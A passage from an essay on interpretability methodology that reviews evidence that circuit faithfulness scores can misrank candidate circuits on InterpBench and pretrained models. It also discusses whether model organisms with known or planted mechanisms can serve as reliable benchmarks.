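If labels can be wrong and organisms unrepresentative, researchers might prefer to forgo labels and choose the proposed circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can use the usual faithfulness scores to make that choice.

They used ten models from InterpBench, a set of transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow specified circuits. They also used four tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand in ordinary pretrained models. To make alternatives of the same size, they removed some components from each circuit and added an equal number from outside it. Equal size matters because a larger circuit would tend to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

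Each circuit gets two scores. Its faithfulness, F, measures how closely its output probabilities match the full model's while other values replace the signals outside it. Those values can come from a different prompt, from an average over prompts, or be zeros. Its held-out performance, Q, is the share of answers to new prompts that match the full model's (for one task, the share that are correct). Q always uses values from other prompts. For two circuits B and W, a misranking occurs when

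Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so faithfulness prefers the circuit that reproduces the answers less well.

Geng and colleagues found misrankings on all 14 tasks, even with values from other prompts. They then ran four automated methods and compared the circuits each method returned from different prompt samples. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Pretrained models | InterpBench models |
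|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average values | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

When the replacement values came from another prompt, the rates for individual methods ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% on the pretrained models and from 2.5% to 16.2% on InterpBench. Most of these mistakes were small, and the preferred circuit's Q was lower on average by one or two percentage points for the pretrained models and by less than half a point for InterpBench. Q comes from 100 prompts, each tested with three sets of replacement values, so some of the smallest differences may be noise.

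The mistakes were sometimes large when Geng and colleagues replaced signals with zeros. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit reproduced 99.89% of the model's answers. Faithfulness misranked it against 72% of the edited circuits, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had a Q 61 points lower on average. No circuit can exceed the known one's Q by more than 0.11 points, so nearly all of that loss must come from cases where a much worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score.

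Setting components to zero is an especially harsh test for these models, because InterpBench's training replaces components with values from other inputs and doesn't guarantee how the models behave when components are zero. With replacements like those used in training, the known and edited circuits were rarely misranked, and the average loss never exceeded 0.34 points. The severe failures are therefore a good reason not to score circuits with zeros, but weaker evidence against faithfulness in general.

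Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which put the circuit in conditions that would not occur in the intact model. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits, trying up to 50 different selections of signals for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both the original prompts and new ones. This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. We would also need to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking to tell whether restoring signals makes faithfulness more accurate.

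Even with Q, researchers cannot tell which circuit is the planted one. On another InterpBench task, the known circuit reproduced 97.8% of the answers, while circuits of the same size found by a gradient-based method reproduced all of them. A researcher choosing by behaviour would have rejected the planted circuit. On a task of completing documentation in Python code, the circuit found by hand reproduced only 34% of the full model's answers, and three of the four automated methods did better on average. Either the hand-found circuit is incomplete or the replacements prevent it from working normally, and researchers cannot determine which from Q alone.

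Behaviour is useful for checking a label but is a poor substitute for one. If a planted circuit fails to reproduce the model's answers, researchers should question the label. If another circuit reproduces them equally well, researchers still need the label or further interventions to find out which circuit the model uses.

### Whether better organisms would be enough

Researchers in an online forum have debated whether tests like InterpBench could do for interpretability what benchmarks have done for AI capabilities. The discussion began with a warning that interpretability has no test that reliably eliminates bad ideas. The example was an experiment in which researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works, which engineers already fully understood.

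One of InterpBench's developers drew a hopeful conclusion from the same example. If people can test methods on a system they fully understand, the many ways of being misled reduce to one problem, making that system realistic enough. That was the idea behind InterpBench, and the developer still thought a better version could help the field make progress.

The reply supported research with known mechanisms but pointed to a dilemma. If researchers train a model realistically, they cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular one, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. So researchers cannot simply aim for a higher InterpBench score, as they would on a test of general knowledge. They still need to use controls, consider alternative explanations and make the other usual scientific checks.

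For now, the evidence favours the reply. The compressed-computation network learned its weights through ordinary training, and researchers still dispute its answer key. InterpBench's circuits are known, but only because of an unusual training procedure. Planted quirks avoid some of the dilemma because researchers can know the behaviour without knowing the mechanism, yet Szablewski and colleagues found that the recipe for planting them can matter more than anything a single score would show. The developer's view could still be right, since Wang and colleagues have shown that some aspects of realism can be measured and improved.

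The two sides could settle much of this by testing whether methods rank the same under different training recipes. A tool that finds 60% of quirks under one recipe and 20% under another may still beat its rival under both. Researchers would plant each behaviour with several recipes, including integrated training and distillation, match its strength across recipes, and score all the methods on the same scale, such as the share of quirks an auditor identifies within a fixed budget. They would then check whether the method that scores best on some of the recipes also scores best on the others.

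Researchers could repeat the comparison with every answer key that experts can reasonably defend. Mayner's two tests on toy decompositions show why this is necessary, because they ranked coactivation and Fisher cosine in opposite orders. The two tests used different decompositions as well as different keys, so a cleaner test would score the same pieces against both keys. For the compressed-computation network, researchers could also remove one output piece at a time. The earlier key is right if this disturbs only one feature, and Bushnaq and colleagues are right if it disturbs many.

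If the same methods consistently score highest across recipes and keys, including recipes that nobody used to develop those methods, researchers would have good reason to use such benchmarks to decide which methods to improve. If the top-scoring method varies, a higher score on one organism would be a reason to investigate a method further, but not to trust it on a model whose mechanisms are unknown.
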